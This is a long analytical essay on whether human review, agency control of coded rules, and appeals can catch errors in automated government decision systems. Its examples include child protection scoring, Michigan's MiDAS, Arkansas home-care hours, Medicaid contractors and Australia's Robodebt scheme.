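Many laws and policies require a human to review automated decisions. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that these requirements rest on an unexamined assumption that people can do the job, and he reads the evidence as showing that they cannot. He argues that the requirements also do harm by making faulty systems look legitimate. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the official who approves each decision, and the agency and the vendor can then blame that official for errors. Several American states have given a similar assurance of human review for their SNAP tools.

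Grimon and Mills's trial counts against the claim that people cannot catch a system's errors at all. But it does not resolve Green's objection to laws that require human review, since five people debating a report and one clerk clicking through 200 claims an hour could both satisfy them.

Critics of human review often cite automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. In a national study of child protection, for example, Wu attributed a fall in findings of maltreatment to this kind of deference. The evidence from experiments with officials is less clear. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave Dutch participants advice, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the advice when told it came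 from an algorithm, including in a final study with 1,345 civil servants.

That result suggests that some of what people call automation bias may be a general habit of accepting advice. It does not show that the civil servants were good at catching errors, since people can trust an algorithm and an expert equally but still trust both too much. The final study also took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, which may have made officials unusually wary.

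From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used software that scored unemployed people on their answers and circumstances and sorted each person into one of three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but Kuziemski and Misuraca (2020), in *AI governance in the public sector*, report that clerks questioned fewer than one result in 100. They attribute this to clerks' lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and belief that the process was objective.

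A low override rate could also mean that the system was nearly always right, but clerks can't have corrected more errors than the number of profiles they changed. If 5 percent of the profiles were wrong and clerks changed 1 percent, they corrected at most a fifth of the errors, even if every change was justified. If half of their changes were mistaken, they corrected a tenth. An agency that publishes only its override rate therefore reveals little about how well its staff catch errors, because careful staff reviewing an accurate system could produce the same rate as staff who miss most of a bad system's errors.

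### When the scores really were wrong

The most direct evidence on catching errors comes from Allegheny County, where a technical fault for a time caused the software to show screeners some wrongly calculated scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared how screeners had treated the correct and incorrect scores.

Screeners had generally moved their decisions closer to the scores after they began using the tool. But they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though an override required a supervisor's approval. In a later version of the paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova call these decisions "corrective overrides". Screeners could make them without knowing about the fault because they had read the allegation and could look up most of the family's history. If a family with a long record of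 serious trouble got a low score, the screener could see that the score did not fit the record.

Screeners were less likely to follow wrong scores, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply obey a machine, but they may still have followed many of them. The scores were also wrong because a fault made them differ from what the model should have produced. Screeners might do worse with a model that works as its developers intended but is biased in a way that looks normal to everyone in the office.

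### Why the results differ

The places in these studies differ in several ways at once:

| Setting | What reviewers had besides the score | Who decided | Obstacle to disagreeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado trial | New allegation and family records | Team of about five | None | Better choices, without following the scores |
| Western county | New allegation and family records | Team of up to four | None | Small effects that faded |
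| Douglas County | New allegation, family and criminal records | Team | None, though a supervisor might review the decision | Two decisions changed |
| Allegheny County | New allegation and family records | Screener and supervisor | Supervisor's approval for the highest scores | Followed scores more, but wrong ones less |
| Polish job centres | A short interview | One clerk | Fear of repercussions | Fewer than one in 100 results questioned |

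The most important difference is probably whether staff have information that the model lacks. The local authorities behind the Colorado tool deliberately left the new allegation out of the model. Staff could see the allegation and knew the model did not use it, which Grimon and Mills think helped them judge when to rely on the score. Giving a model more data may therefore make it more accurate on its own but make its human reviewers less useful.

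Group discussion may also help, since a caseworker can raise a doubt before the decision and a colleague can consider it. But it cannot explain the differences among the three counties in the table that used teams. Grimon and Mills found no statistically significant evidence that larger teams had larger gains, although some racial and social gaps narrowed more in larger teams.

Staff can discuss a case only if their caseload leaves them time. Teams in the western county had an hour for up to four reports, and Douglas County's teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report. That is short for a decision about a child's safety, but it is long enough to read the report aloud and argue about it. Independent information would not have helped the Polish clerks who had no time to think about a profile.

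Any penalty for overriding a system pushes staff towards its recommendation, whether that recommendation is right or wrong. A default can also change decisions where a score alone does not. In Allegheny County, the highest scores trigger a default recommendation to investigate, which a supervisor can override. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the scoring tool reduced the gap between investigation rates for Black and White children from 11 percentage points to about eight, and that this effect was concentrated among high-risk cases, most of which were subject to the default.

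Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that other agencies could investigate high-scoring cases unless the team gives reasons for declining. This would stop staff from ignoring a good tool but also make it harder for them to overrule a bad one. An agency should therefore know how often its reviewers' overrides are right before it discourages them.

These explanations fit the results, but no study changed one condition while holding the others constant. Poland and Colorado differ in the kind of software, the kind of decision and much else.

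### From child protection to benefits

Nearly all of this evidence concerns predictive models that score reports about children, but some of it should apply to benefits. Like a screener with a new allegation, a benefits caseworker who can telephone the claimant has information independent of the system, but she will struggle to use it if she has six minutes per claim.

However, the good results from Colorado are unlikely to carry over to an ordinary benefits office, because they depended on generous staffing. In the western county, up to four people spent about 15 minutes each on every report, or up to an hour of staff time. At that rate, the hypothetical agency with 5,000 flagged claims would need up to 5,000 hours to review them, compared with 2,500 if a single clerk spent half an hour on each. Agencies often buy software because they lack the staff for that much work.

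Errors are easier to establish in benefits cases than in child protection, where nobody can know at the time whether an investigation will protect a child. A benefits claim usually has a correct answer in law, and a careful check can find it. If a rule-based system has used the wrong income, a payslip will prove it. A predictive flag is harder to refute because it indicates only that a mistake is likely, but the reviewer can still establish whether the claim is correct.

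Benefits caseworkers also face different pressures from child protection workers, who fear missing a child in danger. A caseworker may worry more about approving an overpayment than about refusing someone who qualifies, particularly if her agency faces a financial penalty for payment errors. She might then be more willing to override a recommendation to pay than one to refuse, and a single figure for errors caught would not show this difference.

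The child protection studies provide little evidence about language models. If a language model summarises a file and leaves out a doctor's letter, the summary may still read well, and the reviewer will notice the gap only if she opens the file. She is less likely to open it if the agency introduced the summaries to save her from reading files.

### Planting errors on purpose

An agency could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in the system's output. Airports do this with baggage screeners, whose X-ray machines occasionally display a weapon that isn't in the bag. The fault in Allegheny's scoring system was an accidental version of the same test, but the county did not choose which scores were wrong or record every step of its screeners' response.

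To test reviewers, a benefits agency would take recent claims on which experts had agreed, ask the claimants' permission, and put the claims back in the review queue with a wrong recommendation attached. The correct payments would already have gone out, and the software would block any letter or change resulting from the test, so nobody would lose money. Reviewers would know that the agency ran such tests but not which claims were included. The tests would take place during live work because people check more carefully when they know they are being tested than they do in routine work.

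The software would log whether the reviewer opened the relevant documents and for how long. She would record on a short form whether anything looked doubtful, separately from her decision to accept or override the system's output. The agency could then tell whether errors were getting through because reviewers didn't read the documents, didn't notice a problem, or noticed one but didn't override the system.

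The agency could also randomly vary the conditions that may explain the conflicting results. Some reviewers would get half as many claims, some would work in pairs, and some would need a supervisor's signature to override the system. Others would decide before seeing the recommendation, much like the British caseworkers who check benefit advances without seeing the risk scores. The agency would need about 370 planted errors in each of the two groups it compared to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors corrected from 21 to 30 percent. It would need more if a few reviewers handled most of the planted errors.

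Errors planted to test reviewers should be rare, perhaps one claim in 100, or reviewers will become more suspicious than usual. At that rate, comparing two groups would take about 74,000 claims, which Britain's Targeted Case Review handles in roughly a month. A small county would have to join with others or run the test for longer.

The agency should also put some claims with correct recommendations back in the review queue and count how many its reviewers wrongly override. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score. It should plant underpayments and wrongful refusals as well as overpayments, and report the results for each separately. If reviewers caught 80 percent of the planted overpayments but only 10 percent of the planted wrongful refusals, they would be protecting the budget far better than they protected claimants.

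## Whether agencies still control the rules their software applies

A reviewer can catch a wrong recommendation only if she knows what the right one is. In an automated programme, the rule she needs exists in several versions: the law, the manual, the instructions to programmers and the code. If the code differs from the law, a reviewer who learned the job from the software may think its wrong results are correct. An agency controls its rules to the extent that it can find and correct such differences.

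### From statute to screen

When a family has received too much in food benefits, the state can recover the money by withholding part of later payments. Federal regulations cap the amount withheld at 20 percent or $20, whichever is higher, according to KFF Health News' September 2024 investigation *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions*. A hypothetical agency illustrates how that rule can change before it is applied to a claimant.

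Policy staff first write the rule into a manual, and they have to say what the 20 percent is a percentage of. If it is the monthly benefit, a family that gets $300 a month can lose $60. If the manual mistakenly says 20 percent of the debt, the same family can lose the whole $300 if it owes $1,500. Caseworkers and legal aid lawyers could spot this mistake by comparing the manual with the law.

An analyst then turns the manual into a specification for programmers, which lists what the software must do in every situation. Suppose the manual doesn't cover families with two separate debts. A caseworker would probably ask her supervisor. The analyst might decide to apply the cap to each debt, so the family loses $120 instead of $60. This policy decision looks like a technical detail, and an agency lawyer will notice it only if somebody asks her to read the specification.

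The programmer can also make mistakes, such as taking the lower of the two amounts instead of the higher. Testers should catch that one because the result differs from the specification. They will not catch the analyst's mistake, because it is in the specification itself. The program would pass every test even though a family with five debts would lose its entire benefit.

The caseworker's screen may show only the final amount, with no field for entering a fact that would change it. The claimant will notice that her food money has gone, but she will not recognise that the state has broken the law unless she knows about the cap.

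A similar problem occurred in Georgia, where the consulting firm Deloitte built and maintains the state's eligibility system. A defect led the state to take back some residents' entire benefit. Officials identified the defect in April 2022 and deployed a fix in February 2024, but they still needed another change to correct the cases already affected. There were more than 25,000 of these, according to an early report.

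A correct rule can also disappear from the software later. Florida used to give mothers two months of Medicaid after a birth, and in 2022 federal regulators approved an extension to twelve. A state employee testified in court in 2024 that officials had found, more than a year earlier, that the system was giving two months again. The Deloitte director who oversees the system contradicted this, testifying that it had been providing twelve. He then said that a separate defect, which stopped some historical data from loading, may have caused mothers to lose coverage, and that he did not know how many cases it affected.

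### When the software leaves out an argument

Software can also narrow a rule without misstating it. Examiners who make the first decision on an American disability claim must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT. The tool leads them through the five steps the regulations require, without making any predictions, and compiles their answers into a document that judges later read as the agency's explanation.

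Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, warns that if the law allows two lines of reasoning but the software's screens offer only one, the explanation of the decision will contain only that one. A judge who reads it cannot tell whether the examiner rejected the other line of reasoning or never had the chance to consider it.

Talbert's example is a change the Social Security Administration made in version 9.0 of its software to stop examiners from inadvertently using Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a decision. The agency left the regulation as it was. The word "inadvertently" suggests that the agency may have been preventing a genuine mistake. Talbert, a data scientist writing an opinion piece, does not show that any claimant lost a benefit because of the change. He has stronger evidence from immigration enforcement, where officials removed "release"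 from the recommendations a risk assessment tool could make. One study he cites estimated that this halved the number of releases.

In these examples, the agencies gained control over their own officials, probably more than any manual would have given them, while the public and the courts lost some control. American agencies must usually publish a binding rule in advance and invite comments on it. Talbert thinks agencies should assess major software changes under the same requirement if officials have to use the system, its design limits reasoning that the law permits, and its output becomes the official record.

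### What 71 court cases reveal

In *How Do Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas examines where coded rules depart from the law. She analyses 71 federal and state court dockets in which people contested algorithm-based decisions about disability, unemployment or nutrition benefits, and traces the departures to flawed data, problematic design choices and the systems' inherent limits.

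The right repair depends on what went wrong. If the software applies a correct rule to someone else's wage record, the agency has to fix the record. If a designer chose a formula that does not match the statute, the agency has to rewrite the formula. If a person's circumstances fit none of the software's categories, an official has to be able to decide the case without the software. Gules-Guctas concludes that agencies need coordinated legal, organisational and technical oversight, because fixing problems after they cause harm will not be enough.

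Her sample contains only disputes that reached a court, so it is a poor guide to how often systems fail. In her earlier dissertation, *Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Gules-Guctas, 2023), she found that redress depended on claimants who persisted without knowing what had caused the decision, and on whether they could bring a due process claim. For example, a fault that took 20 hours of weekly care from each of 100 disabled people could easily end in a lawsuit. A fault that took $8 a month from each of 50,000 families would cost them $4.8 million a year, but perhaps nobody would sue. Nor do people sue because the software paid them too much.

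The number of dockets also differs from the number of faulty systems, since one system can produce several cases, as Michigan's did. But lawsuits produce detailed evidence, including expert reports and sworn testimony, and Gules-Guctas found that they exposed kinds of error that formal audits miss.

### Michigan: how a mismatch became fraud

Fraud normally requires intent to deceive, but MiDAS, Michigan's rule-based unemployment system, had no step that tested for it. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reconstructs how the system produced a fraud accusation, relying largely on a federal appeals court opinion that in places quotes the claimants' own complaint.

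The software searched up to six years of past claims for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. It created many of these discrepancies by averaging earnings over a quarter. A claimant who earned $6,500 in ten weeks and nothing in the other three would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks. If she had truthfully reported no income for the three weeks without work, those reports would look false.

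It then posted a questionnaire to her online account and gave her ten days to answer. The agency did not call, write or email to tell her about it, and people who had stopped claiming years earlier had no reason to log in. If she missed the deadline, or answered yes to one of the questions, the software determined that she had committed fraud. Her benefits stopped, and the agency demanded repayment plus penalties of up to four times that amount. The letter did not give the facts behind the finding. It often went to an old address, so most people learned of it after the 30-day appeal period had passed. The agency left more than 90 percent of calls to its help line unanswered.

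Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency accused more than 40,000 people in this way, according to Gilman. Calo and Citron put the number at 34,000. A later review of over 22,000 of the findings concluded that 93 percent did not involve fraud. That is more than 20,000 false accusations among the reviewed findings alone, and the rest may have had a different error rate. Gilman attributes the review to the agency, but the court opinion she quotes credits the state's Auditor General.

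The agency had plenty of warning. Suspected fraud rose fivefold in a year, and annual penalty income went from $3 million to $69 million. Administrative law judges repeatedly criticised the agency's evidence, and managers responded by complaining about the judges. The agency had also laid off nearly its entire fraud investigation unit when it adopted the software, losing the employees most likely to have objected that a discrepancy is only the start of an investigation.

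Michigan stopped the automatic findings in 2015, and in 2017 its legislature required human involvement. A class action against the agency settled for $20 million in 2024. In a separate suit by four claimants, two of the contractors paid a total of $180,000. If these payments are typical, a contractor has little financial reason to ask whether a specification matches the law.

### Arkansas: hours that nobody could explain

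Arkansas had trouble explaining its rule, whereas Michigan's wrong rule was simple enough to describe. Arkansas's home-care algorithm used the answers to an assessment to place each disabled person in a category, which determined their hours of care. Before 2016, nurses made that decision and could consider things the assessment did not cover. Under the algorithm, two people in the same category received the same hours even if one lived with a relative who helped and the other lived alone.

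Officials could not explain in court how the answers determined the hours of care, or why a particular person's hours had fallen when her condition had not improved. One reason is that the designers, the vendor and the agency each had only part of the rule.

The lawsuit exposed errors in both the design of the rules and the code. The question about foot problems produced "none" for a person without a foot, a design fault that correct code would not have fixed. The vendor's code also failed to account for diabetes, and it handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which mostly reduced the hours of the people affected. An official with the categories on paper and a few test cases could have found such coding errors by hand, as the designer did at the trial, but the agency had nobody able to do it.

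The design also involved a policy choice, because deciding how many hours each category receives largely decides what the state will spend on care. Upturn's *Public Benefits*, an overview of the American non-profit's work with legal aid lawyers, warns that new technologies can hide the political discretion involved in allocating resources. A legislature that cut care by a fifth would have to defend the cut, but an algorithm can make the same cut look like a measurement of need. Agencies also tend to introduce such tools without much public debate, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020), a review of lawsuits by disabled claimants.

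### Who can change the code

An agency that discovers a wrong rule still has to get it changed. Most American states rely on contractors to build and run the systems that decide who qualifies for Medicaid. Deloitte is the largest of them, with contracts in 25 states worth at least $6 billion in 2024. These systems are generally rule-based.

The states own the systems, and Deloitte emphasises that the states direct how they operate. Ownership should let a state move its code to another supplier, but it does not provide staff who understand the code, and the new supplier would first have to learn a system that its rival had customised for years. Deloitte has run Michigan's Medicaid system since 2006. Matt Salo, a former head of the national association of Medicaid directors, told KFF Health News that the companies hold the expertise and are "running circles around the state capacity".

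To alter a rule, a state usually submits a change request to its contractor. The contractor estimates the hours, the two sides negotiate, and the work joins a queue. Many contracts limit the hours or the number of changes in a year, so a state that needs more fixes than its contract allows has to choose which faults to leave unfixed.

| State | What the state needed | Work or price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
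| Florida | Notices that explain why Medicaid is ending | 28,000 hours, when the state set aside 12,600 a year for all changes | A narrower version at 12,000 hours |
| Kentucky | Repair of a problem that blocked some online applications | $522,455 for over 3,500 hours | First phase ten months after one woman lost coverage |
| Georgia | 35 changes in 2023 | More than 104,000 hours | About 50 years of work for one person |
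| Texas | Permanent fixes to replace manual workarounds | A waiting list of several years | 45 workarounds in use in 2023, one of them nearly 14 years old |
| Tennessee | Changes beyond the original contract | Limit raised from $103.6 million to $417 million in four years | A federal judge still found the system flawed in 2024 |

Florida's case is the clearest example of how a contract can limit the law. Advocates had sued because the notices did not explain the decisions. When the state asked how much work it would take to change them, the first estimate was more than double the hours its contract allowed each year. The estimate for a second, narrower version matched the yearly allowance almost exactly. At Kentucky's price of just under $150 an hour, the full version would have cost about $4.2 million.

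The two sides also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Deloitte says that it repairs defects without charge and bills only for changes. Kentucky's officials described their problem as a "limitation of the system", and the state paid for the repair. The Deloitte director accepted under cross-examination that more hours mean more revenue for the contractor, so Deloitte earns more when a problem is classed as a change rather than a defect. States have little incentive to dispute the classification, because the federal government pays 90 percent of the cost of developing Medicaid eligibility systems and 75 percent of the cost of running them. If the higher rate applied, Kentucky's own share of the repair was about $52,000.

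Deloitte responds that it completes some changes in a day, that it is often not the cause of a delay, and that any large system will have faults at some point even as it delivers benefits to millions of people. Some of the work in the table was also needed because of new laws, not bad code. The investigation shows what happens when a state needs a repair that only one company can make, but because it looked for problems, it cannot show how these systems perform on average.

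Sometimes the state and its contractor deny that anything needs repair. In 2024 a disability group in Michigan warned that the Medicaid system regularly failed to recognise that certain disabled adults still qualified, and the state replied that there were "no issues". Two years later, KFF Health News' *'I just wanted to give up'* (2026) reported that the system had wrongly refused disabled people or steered them into more limited coverage. The lawyer who got one of these refusals overturned, for Marie Noon, blamed an IT error. Deloitte, the contractor, said it had found no anomaly that causes routine denials, and the state said it knew of no systemic problem. Running a set of test cases for disabled applicants and publishing the results would do much to settle the dispute.

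### A new rule with a fixed deadline

New federal law is testing these arrangements in most states at the same time. From January 2027, many adults on Medicaid in 42 states and the District of Columbia must show that they work, volunteer or study for a required number of hours, usually 80 a month, unless they are exempt. States must also check millions of adults' eligibility twice a year.

Before coding Medicaid work requirements, a state must decide, for example, how many months of work an applicant has to prove. *Assessing the Medicaid Work Requirement Vendor Landscape*, from the American think tank CBPP, advises states to look back only one month and to check compliance only at renewal, because this simplifies the software changes and keeps eligible people covered. Simpler code helps claimants in this case, but a state short of programming hours has the same reason to choose it when it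 hurts them.

The Los Angeles Times' *States to spend millions preparing for Medicare changes* (2026) reports an Associated Press analysis of budgets in more than 25 states, which put the likely cost of technology and extra staff above $1 billion. A special federal allotment covers $200 million of that. In Iowa, the consulting firm Accenture, which runs the state's system, estimated in March 2025 that adding a check on work status would cost up to $7 million. By July the figure was about $20.3 million, according to KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law*. By then the federal law had added requirements that were not in Iowa's own proposal, so the rise does not prove overcharging, but it does show how hard it is for a state to know what a rule will cost before committing to it.

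States have had little time to bargain. They had to send notices to enrollees by the end of August 2026 and have the remaining logic ready for testing late in the year. Modifying a contract also requires federal approval, which took an average of 43 days in one recent year, according to Niskanen Center's *Don't let work requirements become the next expensive government tech meltdown*. Vermont's deputy commissioner for health access told KFF Health News that the law had forced the state "to essentially drop everything else we were doing".

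Ten Medicaid vendors have promised discounts and free services worth $600 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *10 Medicaid vendors pledge $600M in discounted, free services*. Vermont could not use the offer from its contractor, Optum, because it applied to a separate product and would have required the state to move to a new system. Some of the deals include free extra services such as fraud monitoring, according to Healthcare Dive. Once staff depend on a free service, the state may find it hard to refuse to pay when the company starts charging.

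If states depend on a few suppliers, a company could solve a problem once for all its customers. But Deloitte told reporters in 2024 that it generally works state by state because each system is customised. This reduces the benefit to states, which are also competing for the same firms' programmers before the same deadline.

Some agencies buy software faster by using a contract that another state has already negotiated. KFF Health News' *How Shaq's Company Piggybacked Onto a $16M Medicaid Contract* reports that Missouri hired SteadyIQ, a company that verifies income, through Arizona's contract. This is legal and saves months of work. But an agency that skips competitive bidding doesn't have to write down what it needs and compare several bids, so it loses an early chance to notice that a product does not fit its rules.

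In October 2026, Democratic senators urged the federal government to impose stricter rules on these companies, a year after opening an inquiry into them (Liss and Pradhan, 2026, *Democrats Demand Tougher Standards for Companies Running Medicaid Systems*). The requirements have yet to take effect in most states, so the evidence so far concerns prices and preparation and cannot show how accurately the new code will decide claims.

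### When the people who manage contractors leave

A government that buys its software still needs employees who can write a specification, question an estimate and test the result. The best recent evidence on what happens when such employees leave is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the Internal Revenue Service by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress. Because the audit concerns tax administration, it applies to benefits only by analogy.

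The tax agency had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, from chatbots to models that help choose returns for audit. Its research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI full or part time, about a tenth of the unit's staff. A team under the chief technology officer lost half its people and two staffing contracts, and paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 projects. The group that governs AI across the agency lost more than three-quarters of its staff and stopped its quality reviews of the internal list of AI systems.

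About 80 percent of the 126 uses involved some contracting, but the procurement office lost over 40 percent of its staff between May and June 2025. Officials then struggled to answer questions about existing contracts because the colleagues who knew the technical details had left. Officials responsible for one identity-checking contract had not known that the supplier used AI.

Losing staff can also leave an agency unable to keep a predictive model up to date. Officials told GAO that fewer auditors would carry out fewer audits, which would leave too little data to retrain the models when tax law changes.

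These departures came from the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce, not from automation, and the Treasury Secretary planned to offset the cuts partly with an "AI boom", according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says*. The audit is therefore weak evidence that software reduces an agency's expertise, but better evidence that an agency can plan to use more software while losing the people who could control it. The IRS had not identified which AI skills it needed, though it agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to do so.

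### When code is easier to control than a manual

Agencies don't fully control how paper rules are applied either. An agency that revises its manual has to hope that thousands of caseworkers read the new page, understand it in the same way and remember it. It can find out what they do only by sampling their decisions. With a coded rule, the agency can make a change for everyone overnight and test it on any case.

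Supporters of "rules as code" want governments to publish the coded version of a benefit rule alongside the legal text, with example cases and the correct result for each. Digital Government Hub's *Digitizing Policy Rules as Code* describes working tools of this general kind, including PolicyEngine, a web app that calculates the effects of tax and benefit rules. Gilman, who is otherwise harshly critical of automation, also recommends rules as code and testing systems before launch.

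For Florida's postpartum coverage, a published test could check that a mother who gave birth on 1 March 2023 and met the other conditions still has Medicaid on 1 December. This test would run, with thousands of others, before every software release. If an update restored the two-month limit, the test would fail before any mother lost her coverage. A legal aid lawyer could also read the published tests and point out a missing example.

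An in-house team could correct the code without negotiating a price, and could ask colleagues who know why the rule exists. But employing the programmers does not guarantee that an agency understands its software. Idaho's health agency built its own care formula and still could not explain it. Tests can also miss errors, because code that applies the wrong rule will pass if the lawyer who wrote the expected answers misread the statute. A phrase such as "good cause" has no complete list of examples, so coding it will always remove some of the discretion that the legislature intended.

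Existing tools show that publishing testable rules is feasible. To find out whether publishing them gives agencies more control, researchers would have to compare agencies that do so with agencies that rely on contractors, and both with officials who work from a manual. The Medicaid work requirements offer an unusual opportunity for this comparison because many states have to code the same federal rule by the same date.

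An outside body could write 300 realistic household cases and have a panel of lawyers agree on the right answer for each, given the options each state has chosen. Every state would run the cases through a copy of its live system, and a group of caseworkers would decide the same cases using only the manual. If a fault affected one household in 100, a random set of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected household. The outside body would repeat the test after the next rule change and record how many days and dollars each state needed to get all its answers right.

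The case for controllable code would be much stronger if states with their own programmers and published tests implemented rule changes sooner and more cheaply than states that rely on contractors. If caseworkers with a manual adapted faster than either kind of software, the evidence would favour the sceptics. However, states that employ their own programmers may simply be better run, so the fairest comparison would be within a state that has both its own team and a contractor. The state could randomly assign each change request to one or the other.

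## Whether claimants and courts can correct a faulty system

When an agency's tests miss a faulty rule, the claimants who lose money are often the first to notice. An appeal may get a claimant's money back, and it also alerts the agency to a possible fault, often with payslips as evidence. How useful these alerts are depends on how easily people can challenge a decision in practice and on what the agency does with the cases it loses.

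### What appeals can teach an agency

Suppose a system makes 10,000 wrong decisions in a year. Five percent of the people affected appeal, and 60 percent of those 500 appeals succeed. The agency reverses 300 decisions and the other 9,700 stand. Better hearings would barely change this, because 9,500 wrong decisions would stand even if every appeal succeeded.

The agency could still use the 300 reversals to find the other affected cases, but probably not if it handles each reversal separately. About six arrive a week. If 30 officers share the work, each sees one about every five weeks, mixed in with appeals about other things. The officer corrects the income figure, writes "income corrected" and closes the file. She has no reason to suspect that her colleagues are fixing the same mistake.

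If the officers had also recorded which calculation produced each wrong figure, an analyst might have found that 240 of the 300 came from one formula. The agency could then have searched its records for everyone it had applied that formula to, including people who never appealed.

Like lawsuits, however, appeals are a biased sample, because people with a lawyer, good records and a lot of money at stake are more likely to appeal. If 60 percent of appeals succeed, that doesn't mean 60 percent of all decisions are wrong. A lack of appeals doesn't show that a system works either, since claimants may not have understood the decision letter.

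### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how an agency can keep losing appeals without correcting the fault in its system. The scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 and used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. The Department of Human Services took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period it covered, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation, Beach (2026) describes this process and calls the scheme "a fiasco in public administration".

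As in Michigan, averaging could turn an honest report into a debt. For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. She would earn nothing while claiming, so she would be entitled to the full A$600.

The claimant's income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. If the department assumes she earned this average while claiming, it calculates that her benefit should have been only A$150 a fortnight. It then concludes that it overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and demands A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

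The department then asked the person to explain the discrepancy. If she did not supply enough information, it treated the discrepancy as a debt and could take the money from later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account. The claimant had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, although a government that claims a debt would normally have to prove it.

*Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) points out that data the departments already held contradicted Robodebt's assumption of steady earnings. Before the scheme, officials matched tax and benefit records and investigated the mismatches, producing about 20,000 debts a year. Without human investigation, Robodebt produced 20,000 a week.

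#### Warnings inside the government

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the law, which required officials to consider what a person actually earned in each fortnight. In February 2015 the Department of Human Services told ministers that, according to this advice, the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, agreed that officials should develop it.

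A few weeks later, the proposal prepared for the cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) was a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. In passages that Beach quotes, it found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed. Morrison has rejected the findings against him. The Commission also concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017 and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

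#### Tribunal rulings that changed nothing

People who received these debts could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to reconsider them free of charge. The tribunal could look at the facts as well as the law and replace the department's decision with its own. But a claimant first had to go through two rounds of review within the department, one of which the law did not require. The department also delayed the formal decision a claimant needed before going to the tribunal. Carney's earlier chapter, *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), adds that internal reviewers often concentrated on basic errors, such as whether the department had recorded a claimant as part of a couple.

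Carney calculates that only one in 2,000 Robodebt decisions reached the tribunal. That is about 400 of the 794,000 debts. The tribunal ruled against the scheme in around 210 of those cases, or roughly half.

The department corrected the individual debts and kept running the scheme. The tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish its reasons. The government appealed none of the 210 cases. An appeal would have led to a public hearing and ruling, and a loss could have invalidated the whole scheme. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

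Some officials responsible for learning from appeals did not read the rulings. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she had not read an important 2017 decision against the robodebt scheme. She said that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person, though the staff had other work. One person could have spotted the pattern by sorting the cases the department lost by cause, without anyone having to read every decision.

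The department had not labelled cases as Robodebt, so when the Royal Commission later wanted to count them, staff had to search the files by hand for people recorded as earning exactly the same amount every fortnight. Staff could not do this for the internal reviews, so nobody knows how many people gave up after losing one.

#### The courts and the bill

Lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid eventually challenged the scheme in the Federal Court. They brought their first case in early 2019 for Madeleine Masterton, but the department recalculated her debt as zero before a judge could rule on whether averaging was lawful. They then brought another for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no proper legal basis, and the court made orders to that effect. Even the experienced barrister in these cases had not known the details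 of how the scheme worked.

According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Carney, relying on the Royal Commission, puts the number of people affected at 526,000. The government refunded what it had collected and cancelled the remaining debts.

A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, also led the government to agree in 2021 to pay about A$112 million in compensation. The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. The court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million in June 2026 without a trial of that claim. The sum consists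 of A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million for running the payment scheme and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

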